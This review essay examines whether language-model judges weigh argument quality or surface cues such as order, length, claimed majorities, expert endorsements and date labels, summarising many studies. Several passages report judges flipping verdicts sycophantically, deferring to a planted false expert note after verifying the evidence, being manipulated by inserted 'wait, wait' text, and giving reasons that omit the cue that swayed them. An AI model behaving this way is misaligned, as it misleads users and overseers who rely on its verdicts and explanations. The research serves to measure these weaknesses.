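Experiments borrowed from psychology rest on assumptions that may not hold for a model, such as that a small change of wording will not matter much. Buchanan and Foster gave Llama 3.1 (8B) the same portfolio choices in sentences and in a compact table, and their estimates of its risk aversion differed by a factor of 60. A larger model, Gemma 4, gave much steadier results. A cue effect found with a single prompt may therefore be specific to that prompt.

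Sample size is another difficulty. The Missouri experiment sampled 145 students, but a thousand responses from one model are closer to a thousand answers from one person, so they provide little evidence about models in general. The model's pretraining data may also have included descriptions of the experiment, in which case even a perfect replication could be the result of memorization. New topics and new arguments reduce that risk.

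The response format can predetermine a study's conclusion. Buchanan and Foster required a single-token answer in their main experiments, and they compare the resulting choices to fast, intuitive thinking in people. But a single token leaves the judge no room to reason before it answers, so shortcuts are to be expected.

These warnings are about seeing too much of ourselves in a machine. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe the opposite error, which they call anthropocentric bias. It has two forms. A researcher may take a failure as proof that a model lacks an ability, when something incidental to the ability caused the failure. Or she may dismiss a model's way of doing a task as not genuine merely because people do it differently.

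A judge whose verdict changes with the order of the answers can still be weighing their content. In *Tampered ML*, Claude Opus 4.6 showed one of the most visible position effects, but in the order where it chose correctly, its explanation identified the planted flaw 92.0% of the time. Wang and colleagues gained their 8 to 10 points by removing the order effect without retraining the models, so the models had been better at comparing reasoning than their ordinary verdicts suggested.

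The second mistake is to require a machine to have the human experiences that a theory mentions. A transformer has no feelings of ease and no examination to worry about, so this requirement would let us reject every persuasion theory without running an experiment. It is fairer to ask whether the steps the theory describes take place. They might, even if the effects differ from those in people. For example, a judge that had learned to associate length with padding, and marked long answers down without examining them, would respond to length in the opposite way from most people but still be judging by a rule of thumb.

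## Whether the quality of an argument moves a machine judge

Both dual-process theories assume that good reasons persuade people who think about them. For the theories to apply to a machine judge, Q, the difference that argument quality makes, must be clearly above zero under at least some conditions. If Q were always zero, the judge might still respond to expertise or length, but it would have no central route for those cues to compete with, so the theories' predictions about when cues matter would not apply.

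Simple tests give mixed results. In *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that models were about as good as people at telling strong arguments from weak ones in a collection of debates with recorded votes. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), an LLM judge rated the researchers' strong framings of several issues higher than their weak ones. However, the researchers counted a framing as strong partly because it comes readily to mind, so the judge may have been recognising familiar talking points. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* reports that models could debate people persuasively but failed to show that they understood how good an argument was or whether it had supporting premises.

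These tests mostly ask a model for its opinion of an argument. Another approach is to see which arguments change its answers.

### Conflicting web pages

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) took that approach in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They collected contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, along with paragraphs from real web pages that supported "yes" or "no". A model received one paragraph from each side and had to answer using only those texts. The convincingness of a paragraph was its win-rate:

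win-rate = contests in which the model gave the paragraph's answer / all contests the paragraph entered

Each pair appeared in both orders, and each paragraph was paired with at least five opposing paragraphs. For one of the five models, LLaMA-2 Chat, the collection contained 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs.

Similarity to the question predicted which paragraphs won in every model except GPT-4. Reading difficulty and range of vocabulary did not predict the winner. Wan and colleagues also edited the paragraphs, using the addition of "Thanks for reading!" as a harmless control. Adding scientific references or a more objective tone did no better than the control, and sometimes did worse. Adding an opening line stating that the text was about the question raised the win-rate substantially, although the line contained no evidence.

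Wan and colleagues concluded that models rely too much on relevance and ignore features that people find important, such as references and a neutral tone. People use these features to judge whether a website is trustworthy, so in persuasion theory they are closer to cues than to reasons, and the finding doesn't show that Q is zero. The study had no pretested strong and weak versions of the same argument, so it is better evidence of which cues work on models than of whether reasons do.

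The researchers also asked models to rate each paragraph's convincingness from 1 to 5, and the ratings had little correlation with the win-rates. This makes Q harder to measure, because a judge's rating of an argument may be a poor guide to whether the argument would change the judge's decision.

The models in that study date from 2023, but later work has found related problems. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports that models favour several paraphrases of the same evidence over independent pieces, although independent sources should count for more. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), models faced with conflicting evidence followed the more recent item more consistently than the one labelled reliable. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), supporting evidence raised the confidence of every model tested, while conflicting evidence mostly had no significant effect.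 Evidence therefore moves models, but its quality seems to count for less than it should.

### Hard legal cases

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, tested more recent models on a task in which responding to argument is part of the job. They used 15 real appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each appeal, which indicates that competent lawyers disagreed about the right answer.

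Four language models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side, 1,200 arguments in total. Twenty configurations of these and other models acted as judges. In each trial, a judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument per side, then named the party that should win. The two arguments always came from different advocates.

Suttle and Lillis used the identity of the advocate as a stand-in for the quality of the argument. Because each advocate appeared at random on either side of each case, the merits of the cases should cancel out, and a judge unaffected by the arguments should let each advocate win about half the time. For a pair of advocates that won m₁ and m₂ of n trials, persuadability is

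p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, p₂ is 50/200, or 0.25. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the same advocate always wins. The judge's population persuadability is the average of p₂ over all six pairs of advocates, weighted by the number of trials.

This average ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 across the judges, so the better advocate typically won 58% to 70% of the time. In the most unequal pairings, it won 63% to 90% of the time. The formula ignores the direction of a difference, so chance alone would raise the average above zero. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge that chose at random would average around 0.04. Every judge's average was higher than that, and all the effects were statistically significant.

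Suttle and Lillis point out that a judge with a low score may have formed its own view of the case, or it may be unable to tell a good argument from a bad one. They distinguished between these possibilities with two further tests. In one, they reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, they asked the judge to decide without any arguments, then gave it a single argument for the opposite result, either with or without a record of its earlier verdict.

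| Judge | Population persuadability | Verdict changed when order reversed | Verdict changed by one-sided argument | Same, with earlier verdict shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.11 | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger reasoning budget | 0.10 | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| Magistral Small | 0.11 | 38% | 86% | 92% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 58% | 82% | 77% |
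| DeepSeek-chat | 0.19 | 16% | 76% | 59% |

The first four judges have nearly the same persuadability, but GPT-5 nano changed its verdict more than half the time when the order changed, and a one-sided argument usually persuaded it. Its score is low because it could not compare arguments. GPT-5.1 seems to have had views of its own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted the opposing argument when it came alone but often accepted the same argument when it came as a reply to its own verdict. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user.

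### Content, form and number

A better advocate might win by finding better points or by putting the same points better. Suttle and Lillis had each advocate write half its arguments from the facts alone and half with a summary of the arguments lawyers made in the real case. If judges respond to content, the summary should help weaker advocates catch up.

The summary had a slight effect. Persuadability fell in 14 of the 20 set-ups, though never by a significant amount. When an advocate with the summary argued against the same advocate without it, the one with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, by margins from 51–49 to 68–32. Only the largest margin was significant on its own. Persuadability also tended to be lower for Irish cases than for American ones. Suttle and Lillis assume that models know more American law than Irish law, and suggest that this knowledge helps a judge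 recognise a good legal point. With only five cases from each jurisdiction, the difference could also be due to the particular cases used.

The effect of the number of arguments varied between judges. Four Qwen set-ups and one of GPT-5 nano chose the advocate that made more arguments in 54% to 59% of trials. Both set-ups of Gemini 3 Pro and one of GPT-5.1 did so in only 43% to 46%. Petty and colleagues had warned that people can use the number of arguments as a cue, and the Qwen result fits that. But Claude, as an advocate, made more arguments per submission than the others, so a judge's preference for or against Claude's submissions could look like an effect of the number of arguments. The arguments were also hard to count, and two human annotators agreed on the number in a text in only one case out of 50.

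None of this establishes that the judges favoured what a lawyer would call the stronger argument. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the machine judges did, but neither rated GPT-4o lowest, whereas the machine judges consistently did. The Missouri experiment, by contrast, used strong and weak versions chosen because people clearly responded to them differently. The legal study shows that something about a better advocate's text, probably including its content, moves machine judges, but it doesn't establish how much of the effect comes from argument quality.

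Suttle and Lillis decline to say how persuadable a judge should be. A judge who can't be moved by any argument denies the parties a hearing, but if the judge always sides with the better advocate, the lawyers decide the case. Questions that divide appeal courts have no agreed answers that would show where a judge should fall between these extremes. Suttle and Lillis call the choice "ultimately a political question", because it depends partly on how a justice system ought to treat people who argue their case badly. The order of arguments doesn't raise the same question, since nobody defends a verdict that depends on who spoke first.

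### When the judge already has a view

The legal cases were close by design, whereas *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined claims on which training has given models firm views. Its dataset, ConvinceQA, has 27,756 arguments about 1,263 claims, of which 473 are subjective, 442 are misinformation and 348 are harmful. The dataset includes structurally matched arguments for opposing positions, as well as bare assertions, which are single sentences with no supporting reasons.

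The judges rated persuasiveness from 1 to 7. One judge gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a 6. Human raters gave both sentences a 1, since neither gives a reason to believe it. All 15 models in the study showed the same tendency. Denials of harmful claims scored higher than the original claims by an average of 0.78 points in Qwen3-4B, 1.57 in GPT-4o mini and 2.51 in DeepSeek v3.2. The largest gap on misinformation was about 3.4 points. Bare assertions that fitted a model's training could score 6 or 7, while well-made arguments for the other side scored 1 or 2.

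Zahraei and colleagues tried four prompts, including one that told the judge to assess rhetoric regardless of agreement. None removed the gap for harmful claims or misinformation, and in 35% to 43% of conditions the instruction to set agreement aside widened it. The effect also appeared when judges marked essays or scored debates, though its size varied widely by model. Gemma 2 (9B) took 3.40 points off a well-written essay because of its conclusion, while Llama 3.1 (8B) took off only 0.24. Most of the models were small, so the results may not apply to the strongest judges in use.

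To address the objection that a true claim deserves a better score than a false one, Zahraei and colleagues invented a person, Dr Soriel Anvik, about whom there are no facts. They trained one model, OLMo-3 7B, on 1,002 documents praising him. The model's score for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and its score for a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on critical documents had the reverse effect.

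These are the most striking examples, but the average changes were between about 1 and 1.7 points. The starting scores are also odd, since "Soriel Anvik is compassionate" scored 7 before training on the critical documents, although it offers no more evidence than "Soriel Anvik is smart". The experiment still shows that training on one-sided material can change how a model rates arguments. But the model may still have been tracking truth as well as it could, because a thousand documents praising someone are some evidence that he is admirable.

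### Congenial arguments and confused questions

People also find arguments stronger when they like the conclusion. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He et al., 2026) describes a 2013 experiment in which Americans rated arguments about oil drilling and immigration. Participants favoured the arguments for their own party's position, but only when the researchers had presented the parties as polarised. The usual explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people weigh evidence in a way that protects the conclusion they want to reach.

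Motivated reasoning explains the machine result poorly, although the result looks similar to the human one. On the bleach sentences even the results differ, because the human raters scored both at 1 and presumably agreed with only one. A motivated reader also tends to overlook the faults of a congenial argument, whereas the judges often mentioned them. Zahraei and colleagues examined explanations in which judges had given a bare assertion a score of at least 5. In 88% of them, the judge mentioned that evidence was missing, then justified the high score by saying the claim was generally accepted. In the rest, the judge credited the sentence with studies or experts that it did not contain.

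It seems more likely that the judges, when asked how well a text argued for a claim, answered partly according to whether the claim was true. The word "persuasive" encourages this, since it can also mean "likely to be accepted", and most readers would accept that bleach does not cure COVID-19. Researchers can separate these meanings in the prompt. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) has a model either play the author of a post and say whether a reply changed its view, or predict as an outsider whether the reply changed the author's view. But instructing Zahraei's judges to assess rhetoric alone did not clear up the ambiguity, though it should have.

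The same confusion arises without persuasion. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked model judges to mark answers against a supplied reference answer. The judges only had to compare two texts, but their own knowledge interfered, and their scores became unreliable when the reference contradicted it.

Models have also done badly at matching people's responses across experimental conditions. Pate and colleagues repeated four studies of political motivated reasoning on ten models, and no model's pattern of support correlated strongly with people's. In the two studies that measured argument strength, the correlations were moderate in one and weak in the other. This is limited evidence against motivated reasoning in models, because the original manipulations worked by making people's party loyalties salient, and the researchers had not assigned the models a party.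 *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* reports that, in pairwise comparisons, arguments that went against a model's prior beliefs received higher ratings for quality.

A researcher could test the two explanations by having the judge first record whether it accepts the claim and then score the argument separately. If the gap disappeared, the judge had been scoring the claim instead of the argument. If the gap remained, and the judge found more faults in arguments for claims it rejected than in equally good arguments for claims it accepted, the human theory would be better supported.

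### Persistence in a judge that starts afresh

Petty and Cacioppo's theory also predicts that attitudes formed by careful thought last longer than those formed from cues. This prediction is hard to apply to an LLM judge, which normally starts each case with the same weights (the numbers fixed by training) and an empty context (the text it can draw on while it answers). Even a very persuasive essay therefore has no effect on the marks the judge gives in later cases.

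Within a single conversation, persistence can still mean that a verdict holds when someone challenges it. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) treats it as a weakness of LLM judges that further exchanges can alter a decision they have already made. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Belief?*, followed the stated beliefs of six models through several turns of persuasion on facts, medicine and social bias.

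Influence can also build up as the context fills. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for a position, had them carry out a long task, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. When the other model tried to persuade them with information, the figures were 72.7% and 27.2%.

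In a separate task, six models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, read up to 80,000 words of political writing without anyone trying to persuade them. Grok 4 then changed 27.2% of its positions on political questions, and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. When GPT-5 looked for material itself, it changed only 1.7%. The difference between the debate and reading results is not purely an effect of persuasion, because the two tasks used different questions, and Geng and colleagues picked safety questions for the debates on which the models already disagreed.

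The experiment also measured actions, for example by giving the model tools and recording which it chose. In one-sided persuasion, stated positions changed within the first few rounds and then levelled off, while actions kept changing as the conversation continued. This does not directly test the prediction, made about humans, that carefully formed attitudes are better guides to behaviour, because the experiment did not compare changes due to good arguments with changes due to cues. The closest comparison was between persuasion techniques. GPT-5 changed its position most often in response to information (72.7%, against 64.4% for elite cues, which appeal to prominent figures), but the technique made almost no difference to GPT-OSS-120B.

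The persuasive text was also still in the context when the models answered the second time, whereas Hovland and Weiss questioned their students again after four weeks. A comparable test for a model would add a long stretch of unrelated material after the persuasion, then check whether changes produced by strong arguments lasted better than those produced by an expert's name. Systems that replace old context with a summary would be especially interesting to test, because a summary might keep a claim and drop its source, which is roughly what Hovland and Weiss thought had happened in their students' memories.

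Only a change to the weights carries over into a new conversation. Training on the critical documents made such a change, and the effect on Dr Anvik's reputation was present after 100, 300 and 500 passes through the documents. But the training continued throughout, so these results show only that more repetition did not undo the effect. They do not show whether it would survive later training on something else, which is closer to the question of whether persuasion lasts in people.

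## Whether more reasoning weakens the pull of surface cues

According to both dual-process theories, cues lose influence as people think more. Psychologists can only encourage thinking indirectly, but researchers have more direct control over how much a language model reasons. Many models now write out their working in a reasoning trace before they answer, and users can often cap its length by setting a reasoning budget, counted in tokens.

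If a model's reasoning trace works like human deliberation, irrelevant features should matter less as the trace gets longer. Reasoning had mixed effects on position bias, but that bias comes partly from the transformer's architecture and may be unusually hard to reduce. A claim of majority support, by contrast, can affect a judge only through its meaning, so a judge that reasons about the claim could discount it.

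### Kraishan's dose-response test

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested the prediction by increasing the amount of reasoning and measuring the effect. The test is based on a theory from decision research that fast, associative thinking produces biases and slower thinking can override them, which resembles the theories of persuasion.

The materials were 30 vignettes, each describing a decision that a manager has to make. Kraishan took them from a much larger benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, choosing five for each of six biases:

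- Anchoring: an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself.
- Framing: a choice changes when the same outcomes appear as losses instead of gains.
- Loss aversion: a loss counts for more than an equal gain.
- Escalation of commitment: people continue a failing project because they have already invested in it.
- Availability: things that come to mind easily seem more common.
- Confirmation bias: people favour information that fits what they already believe.

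Each vignette has a control version and a treatment version, which adds the manipulation. The model answers by choosing an option on a scale of 7 or 11 points. The bias score is

s = k × (μT − μC) / (n − 1)

where μT and μC are the model's average choices in the treatment and control versions, n is the number of options, and k is 1 or −1, set so that a positive score always means a shift in the human direction.

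For example, suppose a model estimates what share of a firm's projects will finish on time, using an 11-point scale. Over ten answers to the control version, its average choice is 5.2. The treatment version includes an irrelevant figure of 90%, and the average rises to 6.8. People's estimates would rise too, so k is 1 and the score is 1.6/10, or 0.16. If the figure had been 10%, k would be −1, and a fall in the estimate would give a positive score. Kraishan also analysed the absolute value of the score, because a model whose estimate moves in the opposite direction to people's is still responding to an irrelevant figure.

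The seven models came from four families, and Kraishan compared reasoning with no reasoning within each family. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 can run with reasoning on or off. DeepSeek-R1 and the thinking version of Qwen3 always reason, so Kraishan compared them with DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Instruct, which do not. The vignettes produced 65 prompts, including a third version of each anchoring item. Kraishan sent each prompt ten times in each of 19 combinations of model and budget, for a total of 12,350 calls.

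The budgets were 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, but they poorly predicted how much the models reasoned. Kraishan sent the requests through OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, and recorded the tokens each call used. Claude stayed within its budget but well below the larger ones, averaging 437, 575 and 620 tokens at the three positive settings. For GPT-5.1, OpenRouter converts the requested number into an effort level, and all three positive settings produced about 117 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 did not stay within their budgets. They averaged more than 1,000 tokens even with a budget of zero, so Kraishan excluded those 1,300 responses. At a budget of 1,024, 79% of R1's calls went over the limit.

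Kraishan therefore measured the amount of reasoning by the tokens actually used. A researcher who plotted bias against the requested budget would have found no trend for GPT-5.1 across budgets above zero, and might not have noticed that the amount of reasoning had not changed.

### No decline with more reasoning

The reasoning models were slightly more biased than their comparators in every family, by 0.031 on average, though this difference could easily be chance (p = .157). The 95% interval runs from −0.010 to 0.074, so if reasoning reduced bias overall, the reduction was probably small.

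The size of the bias also did not reliably fall as the models used more tokens. Claude provides the best test, because its reasoning increased with the budget while its weights stayed the same. Its bias was flat from zero to about 800 tokens. GPT-5.1's bias grew slightly, but that is mostly a comparison between no reasoning and a little. In both models, the signed score moved further from the human direction.

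| Bias | Mean score | 95% interval | Models leaning in the human direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.163 | 0.111 to 0.215 | 7 of 7 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | 0 of 7 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to 0.031 | 0 of 7 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | 0 of 7 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | 0 of 7 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to 0.005 | 1 of 7 |

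In Kraishan's study, only anchoring affected the models in the same direction as it affects people. Framing reliably had the opposite effect. Loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation were also reversed, in every model, but five vignettes are too few to show that this would hold for others. Malberg and colleagues had used the same benchmark and found biases in the human direction. Kraishan used newer models and averaged repeated answers, but cannot tell which difference in method explains the conflicting results.

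The reversals make the study a narrower test of the dual-process prediction than its size suggests. The theory predicts that thinking will correct a human-like bias, but five of the six biases showed no human-like bias to correct. The reversals may also not all be errors. Kraishan suggests that a decision-maker who maximised expected value would produce the same loss-aversion result. If so, the two versions differ in something relevant to the choice, and a model would be right to answer them differently. The test therefore depends largely on the five anchoring items, where more reasoning also made no reliable difference.

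Telling the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering seemed to reduce anchoring. When Kraishan added a line with this instruction, anchoring fell on all five items. The average fall was 0.015, about a tenth of the effect, and narrowly missed significance (p = .057). Kraishan presents the intervention as easy to do and worth testing, which seems about right.

The models made managerial decisions in the vignettes and were never asked to assess a text. No vignette contained strong and weak versions of an argument, so the study doesn't test whether reasoning makes argument quality count for more. The amounts of reasoning were also modest, averaging at most about 3,400 tokens for any vignette and setting.

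Some evidence, also from outside judging, points the other way. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that higher effort settings reduced biases that come from a model's own values in two tasks, one about bets on donations and the other about choosing activities. Longer traces from Claude Opus 4.7 were also associated with less bias on eight of nine separate estimation questions, but the researchers warn against reading this as cause and effect. A first estimate on the side of a threshold that is bad by the model's values may lead to both longer reasoning and a less biased answer. The same caution applies to R1 and Qwen3 in Kraishan's study, because Kraishan did not control what made their token counts vary.

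### Two studies of claimed majorities

Two studies of judging tasks appear to conflict. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, conclude that reasoning does not protect judges from bandwagon bias, the tendency to favour whatever most people are said to favour. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* reports that reasoning makes a judge more robust in every category of bias tested.

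Wang, Lou and colleagues tested five judges on two kinds of task. On four preference datasets, the judge chose between two responses, one of which human labellers had preferred. On four factual datasets, it had to pick the correct answer from ten options. They then added a false statement that most people favoured a wrong answer, and measured how far accuracy fell and how often the verdict stayed the same. Two pairs of judges allow a comparison within a model family: DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and Llama 3.3 with R1-70b, a version of Llama trained to reason like R1. The fifth judge, GPT-4o, writes no reasoning trace.

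The table averages the published results. It uses only mathematics and chemistry for the factual tasks, because each reasoning model has identical figures for history and psychology, which may be a copying error.

| Judge | Reasoning trace | Accuracy lost on preference tasks (points) | Verdicts unchanged, preference tasks | Verdicts unchanged, maths and chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 32.5 | 66.5% | 75.0% |
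| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 20.5 | 76.5% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | No | 36.5 | 60.8% | 59.5% |
| R1-70b | Yes | 27.8 | 67.3% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o | No | 7.3 | 89.8% | 50.0% |

The reasoning judges were not immune. On one preference dataset, R1's accuracy fell from 73% to 37%. But R1 lost less accuracy than V3 on all four preference datasets, and R1-70b lost less than Llama on three, so these figures do not support the stronger claim that reasoning brought no improvement. The differences between model families were larger than those within them, since GPT-4o resisted the majority far better than either reasoning model.

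Accuracy fell much less on factual questions. R1 lost 10 points in mathematics and gained 5 in chemistry, and no judge lost more than 10 points in any subject. This is partly because accuracy doesn't change when a judge switches from one wrong answer to the majority's wrong answer. GPT-4o changed 63% of its chemistry verdicts but lost only 10 points. It is hard to know how much of this was conformity and how much was guessing among ten options without a count of how many changes went to the answer the majority was said to favour.

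*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* made a cleaner comparison by running its bias tests on one small model, Qwen3 4B, with thinking on and off, so the weights were the same in both conditions. The judge compared pairs of responses from RewardBench, a collection covering chat, safety and reasoning problems. To test the effect of a majority claim, the paper inserted a statement that 90% of people believed one of the assistants was better and measured how often the judge's verdict stayed the same.

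Thinking raised the judge's consistency from 86.6% to 91.8% for majority claims, and from 73.9% to 83.5% for verbosity, where the researchers had another model lengthen the worse response. Consistency rose in every category only when results were averaged over the types of task. When a sentence identified an assistant as, for example, ChatGPT or a human expert, thinking made the judge slightly less consistent on both ordinary and difficult chat questions.

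### What could reconcile them

The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. Wang, Lou and colleagues emphasise that a false majority still sways a judge that reasons, while *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* emphasises that judges do better with reasoning than without it. Both could be right, and their results on preference tasks mostly agree in direction.

Some of the remaining difference probably comes from differences in the cue. Wang, Lou and colleagues always put the majority behind a wrong answer, so it tends to oppose a competent judge's first choice. In the Qwen3 study, the majority could apparently favour either assistant. When it favours the response the judge would have picked anyway, the verdict is unlikely to change, which makes consistency look high.

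As a control, the Qwen3 study also inserted an irrelevant sentence, saying for example that an assistant volunteered at an animal shelter. Thinking raised consistency by 4.6 points with that sentence and by 5.2 with the majority claim. The majority claim lowered consistency by 2.6 points more than the shelter sentence did without thinking, and by 2.0 points more with thinking. Most of the gain therefore seems to be a general increase in consistency, with only a little specific to majority claims. The control is imperfect because the sentence also described the volunteer as dedicated and popular, which could itself be a likability cue.

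Neither study reports how often verdicts change when the prompt stays the same. This matters for the results of Wang, Lou and colleagues because R1-70b's accuracy in mathematics before any cue was 37% in the bandwagon experiment and between 45% and 57% in their other three. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) counts only changes beyond chance. Across its twelve bias tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 14.0 verdicts in 100, GPT-4o changed 8.7, and the median judge from 2026 changed 9.7. Newer judges have therefore not clearly improved on GPT-4o, although this comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

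Reasoning may help mainly when it makes a judge better at the task. Thinking raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning problems from 77% to 96%, and consistency under majority claims also rose most on those problems, by about 11 points. In mathematics and chemistry, R1 was far more accurate than V3 and gave steadier verdicts, while R1-70b was no more accurate than Llama and gave less steady ones. A judge that has worked out the answer has less need to rely on other people's opinions, which fits the exam results on position bias.

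Better task performance does not fully explain R1's resistance to the majority, however. On preference tasks, R1 was about as accurate as V3 before the cue but resisted the majority better. Judges also do not resist every cue better on factual questions. Unlike majorities, expert endorsements of wrong answers did little harm to accuracy on preference tasks but lowered R1's accuracy on every factual dataset, by 3 to 17 points. Wang, Lou and colleagues suggest that judges defer to authority when they lack confidence about a technical question.

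### Reasoning about the cue

The number of tokens in a trace may also be the wrong thing to measure. A judge could write a thousand tokens on why 90% of people might be right. This would be more reasoning, but not more elaboration in Petty and Cacioppo's sense, because it would not be about the arguments.

Wang, Lou and colleagues describe traces in which a reasoning judge first gives its own assessment, then mentions the conflict with the majority, and gradually changes its standards until they favour the majority's answer. This looks more like biased systematic processing than a shortcut, but the traces were selected, so they can't show how common the pattern is.

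The same researchers found that reflection can be a cue too. When they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between two responses, DeepSeek judges became more likely to choose the later one. They suggest the models have learned to treat text that follows visible deliberation as a conclusion. DeepSeek-V3 also showed the effect, so a judge can be susceptible without writing a reasoning trace.

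Judges with tools are a harder test because they can check the facts. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four judges access to the files, databases or programs that an AI agent had worked on and asked whether the agent had completed its task. They then added a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict to the judge's. The note overturned up to 40% of initially correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset.

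Verdicts from Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were more likely to flip when the judge had investigated for longer, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.23. Verdicts from GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B were less likely to flip, with correlations of −0.27 and −0.12. These correlations do not show that longer investigation affects the chance of a flip. Difficult cases may require more investigation and also leave more room for doubt, and a judge may investigate further because the note contradicts what it has found.

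Brown and colleagues used a separate evaluator to compare each changed verdict with the same judge's run without the note. In 67% of Sonnet's harmful flips and 75% of Opus's, the judge checked the evidence, reached the correct conclusion in its own words and then deferred to the expert. In one example, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been transferred but still marked the work as a failure. Dual-process theories don't easily explain this, because the evidence was clear and the judge had examined it. But the expert might know of a requirement the judge had missed, so the judge may reasonably have treated the note as evidence.

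Adding a second model to criticise the judge does not necessarily help either. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one model judge a pair of responses and debate its verdict with a critic for three rounds. They tested whether the final verdict stayed the same when they changed the order of the responses, lengthened a response, claimed that a majority favoured one response, or added an instruction to reason first. After one round, verdicts were less consistent under all four changes in every pairing of models, and later rounds did not restore consistency. When DeepSeek-V3 debated itself on one benchmark, consistency fell from 74.8% to 72.1% under a majority claim and from 82.1% to 71.5% under a changed order.

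Some of this instability comes from the design. The prompt encouraged the critic to disagree, and pushing judges away from their first verdict makes verdicts less repeatable with or without a cue. Ma and colleagues also tried a meta-judge, a model that reads several judges' verdicts and selects one or writes its own. Its consistency was usually within about two points of a single judge's.

The critic's own bias also mattered. Ma and colleagues used a critic modified to ignore the order of the responses. After three rounds with this critic, GPT-4o mini's consistency under a changed order rose to 83.1%, from 79.3% when it judged alone. Debate with a copy of itself lowered its consistency to 64.8%. Further discussion may correct an order effect if one participant does not share it, but Llama 3.3 gained little from the same critic, so the result may not generalise.

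### Traces that leave out the cue

A model's reasoning trace can leave out the cue that changed its answer, so reading the trace, as psychologists read the thoughts that participants list, may not show how the cue works. Kraishan cites two studies of this problem. Turpin and colleagues found that models' written reasoning could justify answers that were actually caused by features of the prompt the reasoning didn't mention. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models mention the hints that influenced them less than half the time.

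Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, found the same omission in the brief reasons judges gave for their choices. Six models without reasoning traces compared pairs of responses labelled as dating from 1950 or 2025. The researchers swapped the labels and recorded how far the choices shifted. When the responses were creative writing, the labels shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71%, and it never mentioned the date. When they were factual explanations, four of the six models never mentioned it.

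Two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, did mention the date in 46% and 57% of their explanations of factual answers, but their choices still shifted by 37% and 32%, respectively. Mentioning a cue is therefore not evidence that the judge has discounted it. The models may have considered recency a legitimate reason for their choices, which is defensible for factual answers, though nothing in the prompt suggested that the newer text was more accurate.

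Telling a judge which biases to avoid can help more than asking it to reflect, but not in every subject. Wang, Lou and colleagues tested both kinds of prompt against false claims of majority support. On one preference dataset, a warning against specific biases raised average accuracy from 47% to 66%, and a prompt asking the judge to check itself for bias raised it to 57%. In chemistry, the specific warning lowered average accuracy by 2 points, while self-checking raised it by 8.

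### Argument quality, cue and reasoning budget

None of these experiments repeats the Missouri design. A machine version would vary argument quality, cue and reasoning budget together in the same judge, and no one seems to have published one. The closest study may be *Label Over Logic?* (2026), which compares how source labels bias people and language models when they judge fallacies.

The researcher would write strong and weak arguments on new topics and pretest them, without a cue, on people and on the judge. Each argument would appear with an expert endorsement, with a neutral sentence of the same length, or with nothing added. Using the same weights throughout, the judge would rate how convincing each argument is after no reasoning, with a moderate reasoning budget, and with a large one. As in Kraishan's study, the analysis would rely on the number of tokens used. The researcher would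 also need to confirm that the judge thought more about the argument when given a larger budget, perhaps by measuring how much of each reasoning trace is about the argument's reasons.

The main accounts make different predictions about C, the effect of the cue (measured here against the neutral sentence), and Q, the effect of argument quality.

| Account | C as reasoning increases | Q as reasoning increases |
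|---|---|---|
| Dual-process theories, clear arguments | Falls | Rises |
| Unimodel, brief endorsement | Falls | Rises |
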